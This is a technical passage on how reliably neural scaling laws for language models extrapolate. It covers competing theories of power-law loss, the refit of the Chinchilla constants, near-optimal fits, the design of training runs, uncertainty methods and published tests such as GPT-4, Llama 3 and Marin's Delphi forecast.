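The geometric picture is encouraging for extrapolation. The model in the worked example has 4 × 10¹⁵ parameters, about 250,000 times as many as the largest in Hoffmann's grid. In 12 dimensions, its regions would be just over a third as wide. The power law would continue if the data had the same dimension at a resolution three times finer, which seems a modest requirement.

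The extrapolation could still fail. A sheet of paper looks two-dimensional until the measurements are finer than its thickness, and text might likewise vary slightly in directions that present models don't resolve. If the dimension d rose from 12 to 16, the exponent would drop from 0.33 to 0.25. The measured runs can't exclude this, because going from the smallest to the largest model in Hoffmann's grid narrows the regions by a factor of only about 1.6.

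Sharma and Kaplan tested their prediction on networks trained to imitate other networks, where they could set the dimension, and then on image classifiers and GPT-type language models that were small by current standards. Barkeshli and colleagues make the more basic objection that sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious manifold. The geometric explanation doesn't seem to apply to their random walks, yet power laws appear there too.

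### A switch from one regime to the other

*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses a model simple enough to show exactly where one power law changes to another. A pretrained network supplies fixed features for each example, and training adjusts only a linear layer on top of them. The variance of the j-th feature falls as a power law in j, proportional to j^(−(1+α)). The labels are noisy, by an amount that differs between examples.

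While there are fewer training examples than features, the error falls with exponent α, because each new example helps the model resolve weaker features. When examples greatly outnumber features, only the label noise matters and the exponent becomes 1. The error peaks when the two numbers are about equal, an instance of double descent.

A researcher with runs only from below this point would measure α and miss both the peak and the change of exponent. If α is less than 1, the extrapolation would also be too pessimistic in the long run, so an unforeseen bend doesn't always make results worse than predicted. Someone who knows the number of features can predict the change without any runs, much as an engineer uses the Reynolds number to predict when a flow will become turbulent.

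Levi confirmed the behaviour in simulations. The paper also includes two small tests with real data, one on images that people label inconsistently and one on school mathematics problems, but it is mainly about how repeated attempts at a problem improve the success rate. Pretraining a language model has no equivalent of the fixed feature count, because the model learns its features and a larger model can learn more.

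### Skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al.) treats a model's abilities as a long list of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. It assumes that models learn the most frequently used skills first. If the k-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)), a model with the first n skills fails on a share of the text proportional to n^(−α). The paper also assumes that each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, so n is proportional to the parameter count N and the excess loss falls as N^(−α).

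The excess loss scales with a different exponent in dataset size D. If the model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a skill, it will have learned the skills whose frequency exceeds some multiple of 1/D. The number of learned skills n then grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)).

The theory links two exponents that the Chinchilla law fits independently, so it can be checked. Given Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34 for model size, it predicts 0.25 for data, close to the fitted 0.28. Barkeshli and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla runs is the better fit, but it agrees less well with the theory. It gives 0.347 for model size and 0.367 for data, where the theory predicts 0.26.

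Under this theory, the loss follows a power law for as long as the skill frequencies do, and the worked example relies much more heavily on those frequencies than on geometry. A model with 250,000 times as many parameters would have 250,000 times as many skills, and its rarest skill would be needed about 17 million times less often than the smaller model's rarest skill. If there are fewer skills than that, the excess loss will reach zero sooner than the power law predicts. If the frequencies start to fall more slowly with rank, progress will slow.

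Word counts give indirect evidence about the frequency of skills, which nobody can count directly. The frequency of single English words follows a power law in rank fairly well, but Barkeshli and colleagues found that pairs of neighbouring tokens in FineWeb-Edu follow a power law with a break in it. This is a reason not to assume that the frequency of skills has the same exponent across all ranks.

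Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on artificial tasks with a known list of skills, then looked for skills in real language models by grouping predictions that produce similar gradients. They tentatively reported that the frequencies of these groups roughly follow a power law consistent with the scaling exponent. This result supports the theory only if the groups correspond to skills.

### Power laws without power laws in the data

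In the quantization model, an assumed power law in the data leads to a power law in the loss. The same is true of many analyses of linear models, including Levi's. The random-graph experiments tested whether the power law in the data is necessary.

Barkeshli and colleagues generated an Erdős–Rényi graph, in which every pair of nodes has the same small chance of being linked, and used walks on it as training sequences. Neither the graph nor the sequences contain a power law, because the number of links per node stays close to its average and a walk's dependence on its starting point decays exponentially. The researchers trained two-layer transformers of different widths to predict the next node, making a single pass over each model's data. For each configuration, they tried 14 learning rates and three random seeds and kept the best result.

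The loss followed power laws with a floor, in both model size and data. To judge these fits, they also fitted an exponential, a + b·e^(−cx), which approaches its floor much faster. They then moved step by step towards real language using their artificial corpora, the simplest of which came from a bigram model, where each token depends only on the one before it.

The last two columns of the table give the average squared error of the exponential fits divided by that of the power-law fits, so a higher number means the power law fits better relative to the exponential.

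| Training data | Exponent, model size | Exponent, data | Error ratio, model size | Error ratio, data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 | 7 | 24 |
| Bigram model of English | 0.98 | 0.55 | 56 | 390 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 | 22 | 60 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 11 | 24 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.50 | 0.41 | 15 | 15 |

Barkeshli and colleagues summarise the power law's error as 50 to 100 times lower along the data axis in every case, and 5 to 100 times lower along the model-size axis with one exception. The average errors they report for individual experiments give a wider range along the data axis, from about 6 times lower for a four-layer transformer on FineWeb-Edu to about 390 times lower for the bigram model. The power law still has lower error in every experiment, and it fits random walks about as cleanly as it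 fits real text.

However, fitting better than an exponential is only weak evidence for a pure power law, because a power law with a gentle bend or a sum of two power laws would do so just as easily. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that in nearly all cases the fitted constants changed with the range of runs included, even in Hoffmann's data. Their confidence intervals don't account for this source of error.

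In a scale-free graph, where the number of links per node follows a power law and a few nodes have very many, the results were qualitatively similar, but the fits in model size were slightly worse. So power laws in the data can't be the only cause of power laws in the loss, although they may still be the cause in language.

It is unclear why power laws appear on a random graph. Limited model capacity probably isn't the cause, since even the narrowest transformer had over a million parameters (128 for each of 8,192 nodes) and the graph has only 53,292 links to remember. Barkeshli and colleagues suspect the optimizer is responsible: with the same data and number of steps, larger models reach a given loss sooner. They add that the power law in model size might vanish if someone found the best training method for every size.

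The exponent would then depend partly on the training recipe. Some of their other results also suggest this. On FineWeb-Edu, two-layer transformers had a model-size exponent of about 0.35 with the standard way of setting initial weights and learning rates, and about 0.50 with maximal update parameterization. The batch size and context length also differed, which may explain part of the gap. Still, neither the dimension of the text nor the frequency of its skills should depend on any of these settings except context length.

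The theories can't all be right about language, and they imply very different limits. But they all derive a single exponent, and there is no strong reason to expect a corpus of web pages, code and mathematics to have just one.

### A sum of power laws

Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, analyse what happens when the excess loss is a sum of components with different exponents. A component with a large exponent shrinks quickly, so the slowest one eventually makes up nearly all of what is left. The exponent at any given scale is an average of the components' exponents, weighted by their shares of the excess. As scale grows, the average drifts towards the smallest exponent, and the speed of the drift is proportional to the variance of the exponents. (Zhao and Ren prove this for the gain from a small increase in scale, and the same algebra works for the excess itself.)

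Take an invented example in which the floor is known exactly. At the starting compute, a fast component with an exponent of 0.17 contributes 0.95 nats and a slow one with an exponent of 0.03 contributes 0.05:

L − E = 0.95·x^(−0.17) + 0.05·x^(−0.03)

Here x is compute relative to the start. A line fitted to seven noiseless runs, one per order of magnitude from x = 1 to x = 10⁶, has an exponent of 0.152, almost the same as the Chinchilla law's. The line explains 99.9% of the variation in the logarithm of the excess. It misses the first run by 0.026 nats and every other run by less than 0.01, so with Kaplan's variation of 0.02 nats between seeds, the runs would appear to lie on a straight line.

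| Relative compute | Fast part (nats) | Slow part (nats) | True excess | Fitted line | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.163 |
| 10³ | 0.294 | 0.041 | 0.334 | 0.342 | 0.153 |
| 10⁶ (end of fit) | 0.091 | 0.033 | 0.124 | 0.120 | 0.133 |
| 10⁹ | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.055 | 0.042 | 0.102 |
| 10¹² | 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.070 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.038 |

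Six orders of magnitude past the fitted range, the true excess is twice the prediction, but the error in compute is far larger. The line predicts an excess of 0.015 nats at x = 10¹², but the true curve doesn't reach that value until x is about 2 × 10¹⁸, which is over six orders of magnitude more compute. Reaching the 0.0045 nats allowed in the worked example takes about 10¹⁵ times the starting compute according to the line, and about 10³⁵ times according to the true curve.

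The exponent changes fastest where the two parts are equal, just past 10⁹, which is three orders of magnitude beyond the last run. The curve has no break, either at the end of the measured range or anywhere else. In practice the floor would also be unknown, and the fit could include some of the slow part in its estimate of the floor.

A sum of positive components can only bend this way, towards slower progress. Zhao and Ren's full theory is less one-sided. They assume that a model learns patterns in order of importance, and that the patterns' contributions fall off as a power law with a small correction. The loss due to finite model size then has three main terms:

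A₀·N^(−α) + A₁·N^(−α−Δ₁) − A₂·N^(−α−Δ₂)

The A₁ term comes from the correction. The negative term, where Δ₂ is larger than Δ₁, comes from patterns at the edge of the model's capacity, which the model learns only partly. The negative term flattens the curve at small sizes, and the A₁ term then steepens it. The measured exponent can therefore rise to a peak before falling towards α, so an exponent that was steady or rising over the measured runs may still fall later.

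The exponent drifts in a similar way along the data axis. If web text, code and mathematics each have their own exponent, the domains where loss falls quickly soon contribute little to the total, and the slowest domain dominates. Developers can sample more from the slow domain as the budget grows, but Zhao and Ren show that the exponent declines even with the best possible mixture.

Their theory explains the drift but not the power laws, because it assumes a power law in the patterns. Under that assumption, the full expansion had a median error of 0.00005% on 36 artificial problems with known answers and model sizes from 10² to 10⁸, compared with 27% for a single power law.

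The results were different for real language models. Zhao and Ren fitted curves to the losses of the five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, then predicted the losses of three larger ones, up to 12 billion, on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. The power law with a floor had a typical error of 5.9%. Without the floor, the error was 22%, and the prediction for the largest model was 0.50 nats too low. A simplified version of their three-term expansion matched the five small models best but predicted the large ones worst, with an error of 33%. On a second set of Pythia models, trained on text with duplicates removed, the errors were 10%, 22% and 23%, in the same order.

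A curved formula did predict Hoffmann's runs more accurately. Zhao and Ren used models of up to 4 billion parameters to predict larger ones, setting aside runs with a high loss. The error was 1.34% with the Chinchilla law and 0.79% with a quadratic in log N and log D. But a quadratic can't describe the whole curve, because if extended far enough it predicts that the loss either rises again or falls to zero.

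The Pythia failure doesn't refute the theory, because the three terms have almost the same shape over the 1.3 orders of magnitude in the fit. Small measurement errors therefore produce large errors in the estimated size of each term. Zhao and Ren advise using a wider range of model sizes, since adding more models within the same range does little to separate the terms.

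## Why equally good fits disagree far from the data

Formulas simpler than Zhao and Ren's can also fit the measured runs almost equally well with very different constants. A case with everything else held fixed shows that measurement noise is only a small part of the problem.

### Error growth with the floor and the form known

Suppose a forecaster somehow knew the floor exactly and also knew that the excess loss follows a single power law. The logarithm of the excess would then be a straight line in the logarithm of compute, and ordinary linear regression would give the uncertainty of a forecast. Write x for the base-10 logarithm of compute, x̄ for its average over the n pilot runs, and s for the scatter of the runs about the line. The standard error of the predicted log excess at x is

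SE(x) = s·√(1/n + (x − x̄)²/S), where S = Σ(x_i − x̄)²

The 1/n term comes from uncertainty about the line's height, and the other term from uncertainty about its slope. Far from the runs, the slope term makes the error grow in proportion to the distance in orders of magnitude. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, draw a widening band of this kind around synthetic pilot runs and note that it holds only if the floor is fixed and the relationship is a true power law.

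This example uses nine runs, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale over Hoffmann's fixed budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which makes S 6.8. In the middle of that range the Chinchilla law gives an excess loss of 0.87 nats, so Kaplan's seed variation of 0.02 nats is a scatter of about 2.3%. The last column of the table gives the factor by which the estimated compute needed for a given loss could be too high or too low, at 90% confidence.

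| Compute (FLOP) | Orders from the middle of the runs | Standard error of the excess | Error factor in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²¹ (largest run) | 1.3 | 1.4% | 1.2 |
| 9 × 10²³ (300 times larger) | 3.8 | 3.5% | 1.5 |
| 10²⁷ | 6.9 | 6.1% | 2.1 |
| 1.1 × 10³⁵ (the worked example) | 14.9 | 13% | 5 |

A factor of five is surprisingly small for an extrapolation of more than thirteen orders of magnitude. If noise were the only difficulty, the scaling law would be the most reliable part of the compute forecast. To reduce the error, a forecaster should widen the measured range before adding runs, because doubling the number of orders of magnitude covered reduces the slope error as much as quadrupling the number of runs.

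The result is very different when the floor must be estimated from the same nine runs, because a change in the exponent can compensate for a change in the floor. The standard error of the floor is then about 0.17 nats, by the usual linear approximation. An error of 0.1 nats moved the answer in the worked example by two orders of magnitude, so an error of one standard error would move it by more than three.

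### The Chinchilla refit

Hoffmann's team had over 400 runs instead of nine, which should have let them estimate the loss floor much more precisely. But their published constants were wrong, for reasons unrelated to how the models were trained.

For *Chinchilla Scaling*, the replication team recovered the data from a scatter plot in Hoffmann's paper. Each point's position gave a model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01 nats. The team extracted 245 runs and excluded five with unusually high losses, all of which had used fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter. They then fitted Hoffmann's formula using the same measure of error. They estimated the standard errors by bootstrapping: they drew 240 runs at random from the remaining 240, with repeats allowed, refitted the formula, and repeated this 4,000 times.

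| Constant | Original, unrounded | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 | 1,293.2 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The large standard error of B is less serious than it looks, because most of it reflects uncertainty in β. The runs fix the size of the data term B/D^β fairly well at the dataset sizes tested, so a larger β requires a larger B.

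Two mistakes explain why the columns differ and why the published law fits poorly. Hoffmann's team rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 10¹¹ tokens. More seriously, their fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. This made the values so small that the optimizer's stopping rule ended the search before it reached the best fit. Hoffmann's team confirmed this second mistake after the first version of the replication appeared.

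The stopping problem also explains why some published error bars were so narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported that the optimal model size grows as compute to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. The replication's 80% interval for the same exponent is about 0.05 wide, which is 50 times wider. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the published one would have required 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000. Each refit in Hoffmann's bootstrap had also stopped early, close to where it started, so the results barely varied.

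Anyone can redo the worked example with the new constants. Along the compute-optimal path, the Chinchilla law becomes L − E = H·(C/6)^(−αβ/(α+β)), and Zhao and Ren give the coefficient in closed form:

H = (α + β)·(A/β)^(β/(α+β))·(B/α)^(α/(α+β))

With the refitted values this is

L(C) − E = 1,968·(C/6)^(−0.1783)

The target is still an excess of 0.0045 nats, which is 4.4 × 10⁵ times smaller than the coefficient. C/6 must therefore be (4.4 × 10⁵)^(1/0.1783), or about 5 × 10³¹, so the run needs about 3 × 10³² FLOP, compared with the original estimate of 1.1 × 10³⁵. It would also use about 11 training tokens per parameter instead of 1,150.

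The mistake that caused most of the poor fit had the smaller effect on the forecast. Restoring the missing digits closed 87% of the gap in log-likelihood (a measure of how well a law matches the data) between the published law and the refit, and the residuals in the replication's plots no longer looked obviously wrong, but the estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI fell only to 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Finishing the optimization closed the other 13% and lowered the estimate by another factor of 200. At both ends of Hoffmann's fixed budgets, the unrounded original and the refit predict compute-optimal losses within 0.02 nats of each other, so plotting the two curves over the measured range would not reveal how much their compute estimates differ.

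The refit uses only 240 of the more than 400 runs, with losses read from the colours in a plot, and its standard errors assume that the Chinchilla formula is correct. But it fits the runs available outside DeepMind better than the original does, so its constants are the better choice for a forecaster who uses the Chinchilla law.

### Near-optimal fits

A fitting program returns one set of constants, but other sets may fit the data almost as well. Mlodozeniec and Frei call this a Rashomon effect, a term the statistician Leo Breiman used for cases where many different models explain the same data about equally well.

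The standard procedure runs a local optimizer from many initial guesses, adjusts the constants each time until small steps no longer reduce the error, and keeps the best result. Hoffmann's grid had 4,500 starting points. The best result doesn't show whether a better fit exists somewhere between the starting points, or how different the next-best fits are.

Mlodozeniec and Frei replaced this search with one that can rule out whole regions of parameter values. They rewrite each term of the law as

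A·x^(−α) = c·r^(ln(x/x_min)), where c = A·x_min^(−α) and r = e^(−α)

x is a measure of scale, and x_min is its smallest value in the data. In this form, raising E, c or r never lowers the predicted loss of a measured run. So in any box of parameter values, the corner with the lowest values gives the lowest prediction for every run, and the opposite corner gives the highest. If a run's measured loss lies outside the interval between these two predictions, every fit in the box misses it by at least the distance to the interval. Adding up these distances over the runs gives a lower bound on the fitting error anywhere in the box.

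The program discards a box if its lower bound is worse than the best fit found so far, and otherwise cuts it in two and repeats. When it stops, it has a fit that is provably within a chosen distance of the best possible. A variant of the search finds the highest and lowest predictions at a larger scale among all fits whose error is within, say, 1% of the minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei call the range between them a certified prediction band.

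A demonstration on artificial data used ten runs between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP. The losses followed a power law whose exponent changes from 0.47 to 0.33 near 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, with 2% noise added. Two fits of an ordinary power law with a floor had errors that differed by less than 0.12%. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, however, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. The certified band at that scale ran from a loss of 0.120 to 0.239.

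The curve that generated the data has no floor, and its published constants give a loss of 0.045 at that scale, far below the whole band. A power law with a floor can't represent a break, so the fit uses the floor term to account for the flattening after the break, and every near-optimal fit levels off too soon. The certificate is still valid because it covers only fits of the chosen formula, not the true curve. An analyst would probably have noticed the problem here, because the reported fitting error implies that the best fit misses the runs by about 6% on average, well above the noise. A break outside the measured range would not affect the fitting error.

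Mlodozeniec and Frei built this example to be ambiguous, so the 74.6 can't be taken as typical. Their results on real data are more informative but less rigorous. They used four sets of runs: the recovered Chinchilla data, runs read off from the plots in Meta's Llama 3 report, Krajewski's suite, and the fitted part of Delphi. For each set, they ran the standard procedure from 3,125 starting points, then looked for other constants that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute and 20 tokens per parameter, the most extreme of these fits gave estimates of the compute needed for a target loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

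They found those extremes by local search, so the full range of fits at least as good as the standard one can only be wider. But the standard procedure had not found the best fit. Its error was 2% to 180% above the minimum, so the bands included alternatives that a better search would have excluded. Starting from more points generally narrowed the bands, but not reliably. On the Llama 3 runs, 32 starting points happened to give a better fit than 3,125. They did not have enough compute to certify the bands for a law with five constants at such tight tolerances. Nobody knows yet how much of the 14-fold to 146-fold disagreement would remain after a perfect search.

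Even with a perfect search, someone would have to decide how close to the minimum a fit must be to count. A tolerance of 1% isn't a confidence level. The tolerance should depend on the noise, which is hard to estimate because most of these runs used only one random seed. The bands are best read as a check on quoting a single fit. They cover an extrapolation of 2.5 orders of magnitude, and the worked example goes more than five times as far.

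### Runs that share one ratio

How much the constants can trade off against each other depends partly on which models the researchers trained. Many teams train every model in a series at the same number of tokens per parameter, often 20, because this is roughly the compute-optimal ratio. That is sensible for training a good model, but keeping the ratio fixed makes it hard to estimate the Chinchilla law's constants.

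With D = kN for every run, the law becomes

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·k^(−β)·N^(−β)

If α and β are equal, both terms shrink at the same rate as the models grow, so the runs determine only the sum A + B·k^(−α), not A or B separately. For example, if both exponents are 0.35 and k is 20 tokens per parameter, the pair A = 482, B = 2,085 and the pair A = 1,000, B = 607 give identical losses for every model in the series, however large. At 200 tokens per parameter, the second pair predicts an excess loss 35% higher than the first. The compute-optimal ratio is 66 tokens per parameter under the first pair and 0.24 under the second, so a developer who had trained at 20 would move to more data per parameter under one fit and less under the other.

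If the exponents differ a little, the runs can separate A from B in principle, but only by measuring a slight difference in curvature. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* proves that the condition number grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents. The condition number measures how much more tightly the runs constrain the best-determined combination of A and B than the worst-determined one. Hoffmann's rounded exponents have a gap of 0.06, whose inverse square is 278. The refitted exponents have a gap of 0.018, which raises the inverse square to about 3,100.

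A forecaster who keeps the same ratio of data to model size can avoid the problem by fitting a single power law with a floor, without estimating A and B separately. Errors arise when someone uses the separate constants to choose a different ratio, or to say how much of the loss is due to model size and how much to data.

The same paper tested two designs on about 1,900 small language models, with 5 to 77 million parameters. The narrow design used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The grid design crossed 10 model sizes with 12 dataset sizes, so the ratio varied much more widely. The narrow design gave the closer fit to its own training runs, but the grid predicted held-out runs better. Its typical error was 0.156 nats, compared with 0.237 for the narrow design, and it had the lower error in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. These comparisons reuse the same trained models with different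 optimizer seeds, so they amount to far fewer than 1,500 independent tests. On Wikipedia text, the narrow design implied that the best model size grows as C^0.36, while the grid implied C^0.68. The grid's fit set the loss floor to zero, the lowest value allowed, which is a reason to distrust its exponent too.

The advantage is less consistent elsewhere. When the researchers drew comparable subsets from ten public releases of training losses, the grid-like subsets won 50% of the time, and only 47% on the five releases made up of fully trained runs. They won 53% to 76% of the time when only the grid-like subset varied its ratios enough to pass the paper's test for a well-conditioned fit, though this was usually a much looser version of the test. The theory doesn't depend on model size, but 77 million parameters is very small, and other errors can easily outweigh this one at larger scales.

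The paper's recommended design is easy to adopt. A team picks two ratios that are far apart, assigns half of the runs to each, and spaces the model sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale. For 20 runs, ratios of 20 and 400 meet the paper's threshold for a well-conditioned fit. Ratios of 20 and 100 fail the quick version of the test but can still pass an exact calculation for the planned model sizes. Of 24 published designs, 11 passed the quick test. Hoffmann's passed comfortably because training many model sizes at each fixed budget spread its ratios from 0.04 to 341.

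The Chinchilla runs varied the ratio of parameters to training tokens, which helps to separate A from B. Varying the ratio does much less to separate the floor from the exponents, and the estimated floor still moved by 0.12 nats when someone finished the optimization. Separating the floor from the exponents takes runs whose loss comes closer to the floor.

### The parabola shortcut

Hoffmann's team also estimated the best model size without fitting the whole law. At each fixed compute budget, they trained models of several sizes, fitted a parabola to loss against log N, and took its lowest point as the best size. They then fitted a power law to the best sizes across budgets to get the exponent for model size. Mlodozeniec and Frei report that Czech and colleagues showed in 2026 that this method can be biased when the sizes span a wide range or are off-centre, and when α and β differ.

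The reason is that the curve at a fixed budget isn't a parabola. It is the sum of a term that falls as N^(−α) and one that rises as N^β, and if α is larger than β, the curve is steeper on the side of the small models. For sizes spread evenly from N*/m to N*·m around the true optimum N*, a least-squares parabola has its minimum too far to the right, by a factor of approximately

exp[(α − β)·(ln m)²/10]

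With Hoffmann's rounded exponents and model sizes up to ten times above and below the optimum, the parabola method's error is about 3%. With exponents of 0.5 and 0.2, it would be about 17%. The error is the same at every budget, so it doesn't affect the fitted exponent. The exponent is wrong only if the range of sizes shifts relative to the optimum as the budget grows, for instance because a team can't train the largest models at its highest budgets. An extrapolation would then carry that shift forward. This matters less for the compute forecast than the uncertainty in the loss floor, because the parabola method is used to choose N and D and provides little information about the lowest loss they can reach.

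### Error bars that allow for more than noise

Bootstrapped errors and certified bands both assume the formula is correct. Bayesian methods can relax this assumption by assigning probabilities to many curve shapes, including some with breaks. The forecast then averages over the shapes that fit the measured runs, so its spread includes some of the uncertainty about the formula.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, trained a transformer on randomly generated artificial scaling curves. They showed it the first part of each curve and trained it to predict a probability distribution for the rest. Given the start of a real curve, the network returns a distribution directly, much faster than conventional Bayesian sampling. The artificial curves act as the prior, the assumptions a Bayesian method starts from. Some fall smoothly,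 some fall with one to three breaks, and some fall, rise and fall again, as in double descent. Lee and colleagues report that, on many real curves, the method gave better point predictions and uncertainty estimates than the alternatives they tried.

Lee and colleagues' choice of where to cut the artificial curves matters most for a long extrapolation. They cut a falling curve only after its last break, and a curve with a rise only during or after the rise. In training, therefore, a curve that was falling at the cut never broke again. They did this deliberately, arguing that almost anything could happen after an unexpected break and that allowing for one would make the predictions too uncertain to be useful. That is reasonable for predictions a short way past the data, but in a forecast at 10³⁵ FLOP, an unexpected break is the possibility a cautious reader would most want the error bar to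 include.

A different prior could put it back, but the width of the interval would then depend on a number that the runs hardly constrain. If a break has a 5% chance of occurring in each order of magnitude, the chance of getting from Hoffmann's largest budget to the worked example without one is about 50%. At 1% per order, it is 87%. Seeing no break over the 2.7 orders of the fixed budgets is only 1.1 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one, so the data would barely change a forecaster's opinion about the rate. The prior would also have to cover the size and direction of the breaks.

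Conformal prediction is another method, and it needs no prior. A researcher fits a law, uses it to predict calibration runs that were left out of the fit, and records the error of each prediction. These errors set the width of the interval for the next prediction. With 19 calibration runs, for example, an interval that extends above and below the prediction by the largest error will contain the next result at least 95% of the time, regardless of the shape of the true curve or how poor the formula is.

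That guarantee requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, so its error must be as likely as any of theirs to be the largest. A run at a much larger scale doesn't meet this requirement, because the expected error grows with distance from the fitted range, even when the floor is known and the power law is true. An interval calibrated just past the fitted range will therefore be too narrow further out. A researcher could correct for that by dividing each error by the standard error from the regression formula, but the correction would rely on the power-law assumption that the method was meant to avoid.

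The sum of two power laws in the previous section shows how quickly the coverage can fail. The line fitted up to 10⁶ times the starting compute was 24% too low at 10⁹ and 50% too low at 10¹². An interval calibrated on runs at 10⁹ would be about half as wide as it needed to be at 10¹², even though that curve has no break. Calibration would capture a sharper bend only if some calibration runs lay beyond it, and a developer with those runs would already have measured the bend.

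## How far predictions have been tested

Researchers can test an extrapolation directly by training a larger model and comparing its loss with the prediction. In his doctoral thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), Jonathan Rosenfeld fitted a formula based on model size and dataset size to small image classifiers and language models, then checked it on larger ones he had held out. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022), Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai argued that researchers should judge every scaling law this way, because the formula that fits best is often not the one that extrapolates best.

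In most tests of extrapolation, the large runs already exist and the researcher leaves them out of the fit. The researcher can then try several formulas and report the one that best predicts those runs. Announcing a prediction before the run ends prevents this, but few developers have done so publicly.

### GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3

In the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) reported that the power law found by Kaplan's team continued for another two orders of magnitude with only small deviations. Over that range, a law in which loss keeps falling toward zero can look much like one in which it levels off at a floor, so the result is weak evidence about which form is right.

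OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the longest tested extrapolation of loss that any developer has published. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss. If GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates, the largest model in the fit would have used about 2 × 10²¹, close to the largest of Hoffmann's fixed compute budgets. The often-quoted factor of 1,000 refers to a separate prediction of success on programming problems.

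The GPT-4 Technical Report shows GPT-4's final loss on the predicted curve but gives no numerical error. OpenAI says it made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using any partial results, but it published the prediction only after the run had succeeded. The test text was OpenAI's internal code, so the result doesn't show how well the method would predict loss on ordinary prose.

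Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) extrapolated almost as far for a different purpose, choosing a model's size. Its scaling study used 133 runs, by Mlodozeniec and Frei's count, at ten compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. Meta extended the fit to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3,800 times the largest budget, and got an optimal size of 402 billion parameters. It then built a model with 405 billion. This didn't test the scaling law, because Meta didn't train a model of another size with the same compute for comparison. Meta did check its prediction for a benchmark of science questions.

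### Delphi

*Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit* (Will Held and the Marin community, 2026) describes a forecast made with Marin's Delphi suite. Marin registered a prediction for the 10²³ FLOP run in advance and reports that the final loss came within 0.2% of it. The project released the runs, so outsiders can examine them in detail.

Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, scored the forecast on all seven held-out runs: three random seeds at 10²¹ FLOP, three at 10²² and one at 10²³. The average error was 0.018 nats. For a loss between 2 and 3 nats, that is 0.6% to 0.9%, several times the headline 0.2%. If both figures refer to the same loss, the forecast missed the six smaller runs by about 0.02 nats on average and was most accurate on the largest run, which was farthest from the fit. Errors normally grow with distance, so the 0.2% is probably partly luck.

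Accuracy depended heavily on the fitting method. Li and Liu fitted a plain Chinchilla law to the same 81 small runs, and its average error on the seven large ones was 0.149 nats, eight times that of the team's forecast. They then corrected the law's errors with TabPFN, a general-purpose network for predicting entries in tables of numbers, which reduced the average error to 0.009 nats. The corrected law's error was 0.005 or 0.006 nats at the two lower budgets but 0.032 at 10²³ FLOP, where the team's forecast had been very accurate. Li and Liu made these predictions after the results were public.

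*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) fits a power law from compute to loss in bits per byte on the smallest models in the same Delphi suite and uses it to predict the larger ones. The predictions become inaccurate once enough of the larger models are held out. The Delphi runs therefore support a 300-fold extrapolation for one well-chosen fit, but other reasonable fits fail over shorter extrapolations.

### The tuning behind a straight line

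Delphi's accuracy also depended on extensive preparation. Li and Liu describe a sweep of 3,737 training runs that varied seven optimizer settings across 24 combinations of model width, batch size and training length. In the resulting recipe, Marin's rule for the learning rate includes the factor (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For the largest run, with 628 billion tokens, this factor alone cuts the learning rate to about a fifth of what it would be at T₀.

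Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested how much tuning optimizer settings matters. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked their choices at 67 and 134 million, and kept models of 268 million for the final test. At each scale they drew optimizer settings at random and kept the best results. With four configurations per scale, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to estimate one, and with 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly. They needed 256 configurations per scale to get an accurate law.

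Small models need the most tuning because fewer settings suit them. Only 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Lourie and colleagues expect the error left by a random search of M runs to shrink as

M^(−2/γ)

where γ is the effective number of settings that matter near the optimum. If γ is 4, four times as many runs halve the error. If γ is 1, as they found for their larger models, the same increase cuts it sixteenfold. A researcher who tunes every size equally will therefore leave the small models with more avoidable loss, as in Porian's untuned runs.

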